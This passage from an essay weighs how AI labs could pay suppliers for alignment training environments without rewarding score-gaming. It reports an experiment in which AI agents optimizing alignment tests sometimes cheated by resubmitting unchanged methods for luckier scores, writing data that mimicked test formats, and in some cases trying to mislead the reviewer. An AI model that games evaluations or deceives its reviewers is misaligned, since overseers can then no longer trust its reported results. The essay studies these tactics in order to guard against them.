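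Paying suppliers for alignment could also make a model look better without making it safer. Suppliers would remove the faults that tests reveal, while deeper ones might remain, and the public and the lab would lose an early warning. This is a serious objection to paying for good scores on familiar tests, but a weaker one to safety environments in general, since leaving visible faults in place doesn't remove the hidden ones. A lab can also keep much of the warning by training a comparison model without the safety environments and publishing how it behaves.

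### What happens when someone optimizes an alignment score

Chen and colleagues provide the best available evidence on this, though they studied AI agents, not companies. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults in small open models. For each fault, they tried to improve results on three to five tests, knowing the tests' names but never seeing the questions. They didn't know that a further test existed.

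The agents' top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's result on the hidden test. The methods selected for further testing also mostly reduced the faults in simulated conversations of one to five turns, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized a single test, the improvement didn't generalize. A lab that wants to pay for alignment should therefore use several different tests for each behavior and keep at least one secret.

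Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated the format of a test, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault.

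Suppliers might cheat more often, since their income would depend on the score. The agents also weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so 2.4% is a poor guide to what a determined cheater would do. Even honest suppliers could profit from luck by submitting many versions of an environment. The best score among them will usually be too high, as it is when a lab picks the best of several checkpoints. The lab should choose a version using one set of training runs and base the payment on a new set.

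In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimizing that same score, so the result may overstate the model's alignment. The experiment also suggests that labs may soon be able to reduce known faults cheaply by themselves. Outside suppliers would then be most useful for faults that nobody has yet learned to measure, which are the hardest to write into a contract.

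Researchers disagree about whether alignment work should have numerical targets. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes scoring auditing tools by how well they help AI agents find problems in specially built test models. Marks argues that without such measures, it is hard to tell which research is working or to explain to newcomers what they should do.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that any proxy for alignment is likely to be bad. Marks agreed about bad metrics but defended this one. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, was more sympathetic to the proposal but worried that the misalignment in the test models would differ too much from the kinds that matter most.

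Ngo's objection is stronger when money is involved, because a researcher can ignore a misleading score more easily than a company can ignore its main source of income. The hidden tests in Chen and colleagues' study partly address it, since they show that optimizing a varied set of scores can produce real changes in behavior. They don't address Greenblatt's concern, because they covered only ten well-known faults in models that weren't trying to hide anything.

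### Making the payments harder to game

Secret tests are the most obvious protection, but suppliers learn something about what the hidden test rewards from each payment, so the lab would have to replace the test regularly. That can take a lot of work. Marks estimates that building one well-known test model for audits took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3. The lab also has an interest in looking good, so an independent organization should hold the tests.

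A lab could hold back half of each payment for a year and reduce it if the benefit faded or harm appeared. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, and an environment's effect on ordinary users may not be clear for months. But a startup with sales of $1 million a quarter would always be waiting for about $2 million, which favors large suppliers. The lab may also have replaced the model by the end of the year, and it would be hard to separate one environment's lasting effect from the effects of everything that came after it.

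A lab can't afford to retrain the model leaving out each environment in turn, but it could test a few chosen at random. For example, it could test 4 of 40 environments and pay only those suppliers, at ten times the measured value. On average, each supplier would receive the right amount, and none could know in advance which environments the lab would test. By the earlier estimate for detecting a 1-point effect, this would take 180 training runs instead of 1,476, which is still a lot. Paying ten times the measured value also multiplies any measurement error by ten.

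Random retraining may work better as a deterrent. The lab could pay everyone according to an estimate that takes less compute than retraining, then check it by retraining without a few randomly chosen environments. If gaming the estimate earned a supplier $50,000 and the lab checked one environment in ten, gaming would be unprofitable on average only if a supplier who was caught had to return the money and pay a fine of more than $450,000. This assumes that the check always detects gaming, which it wouldn't. A small supplier might also be unable to pay such a fine.

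The lab could also pay for the effect of a group of environments, which it can measure with far fewer runs. The payment would then cover effects that appear only when environments are combined. But in a large group, each supplier has little reason to do good work. Suppose 20 suppliers share a payment equally and one of them spends $30,000 on a better grader, which raises the group's payment by $100,000. That supplier gets only $5,000 of the increase, so it loses $25,000 overall.

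Treating each supplier's whole catalog as one group avoids this problem, because the supplier keeps the full reward for its own improvements. The supplier can also no longer profit from copying its own products, or sell a harmful environment with its remedy and be paid only for the remedy. The lab would still need a way to find which product in the catalog was doing harm, but the supplier would now have a financial reason to help.
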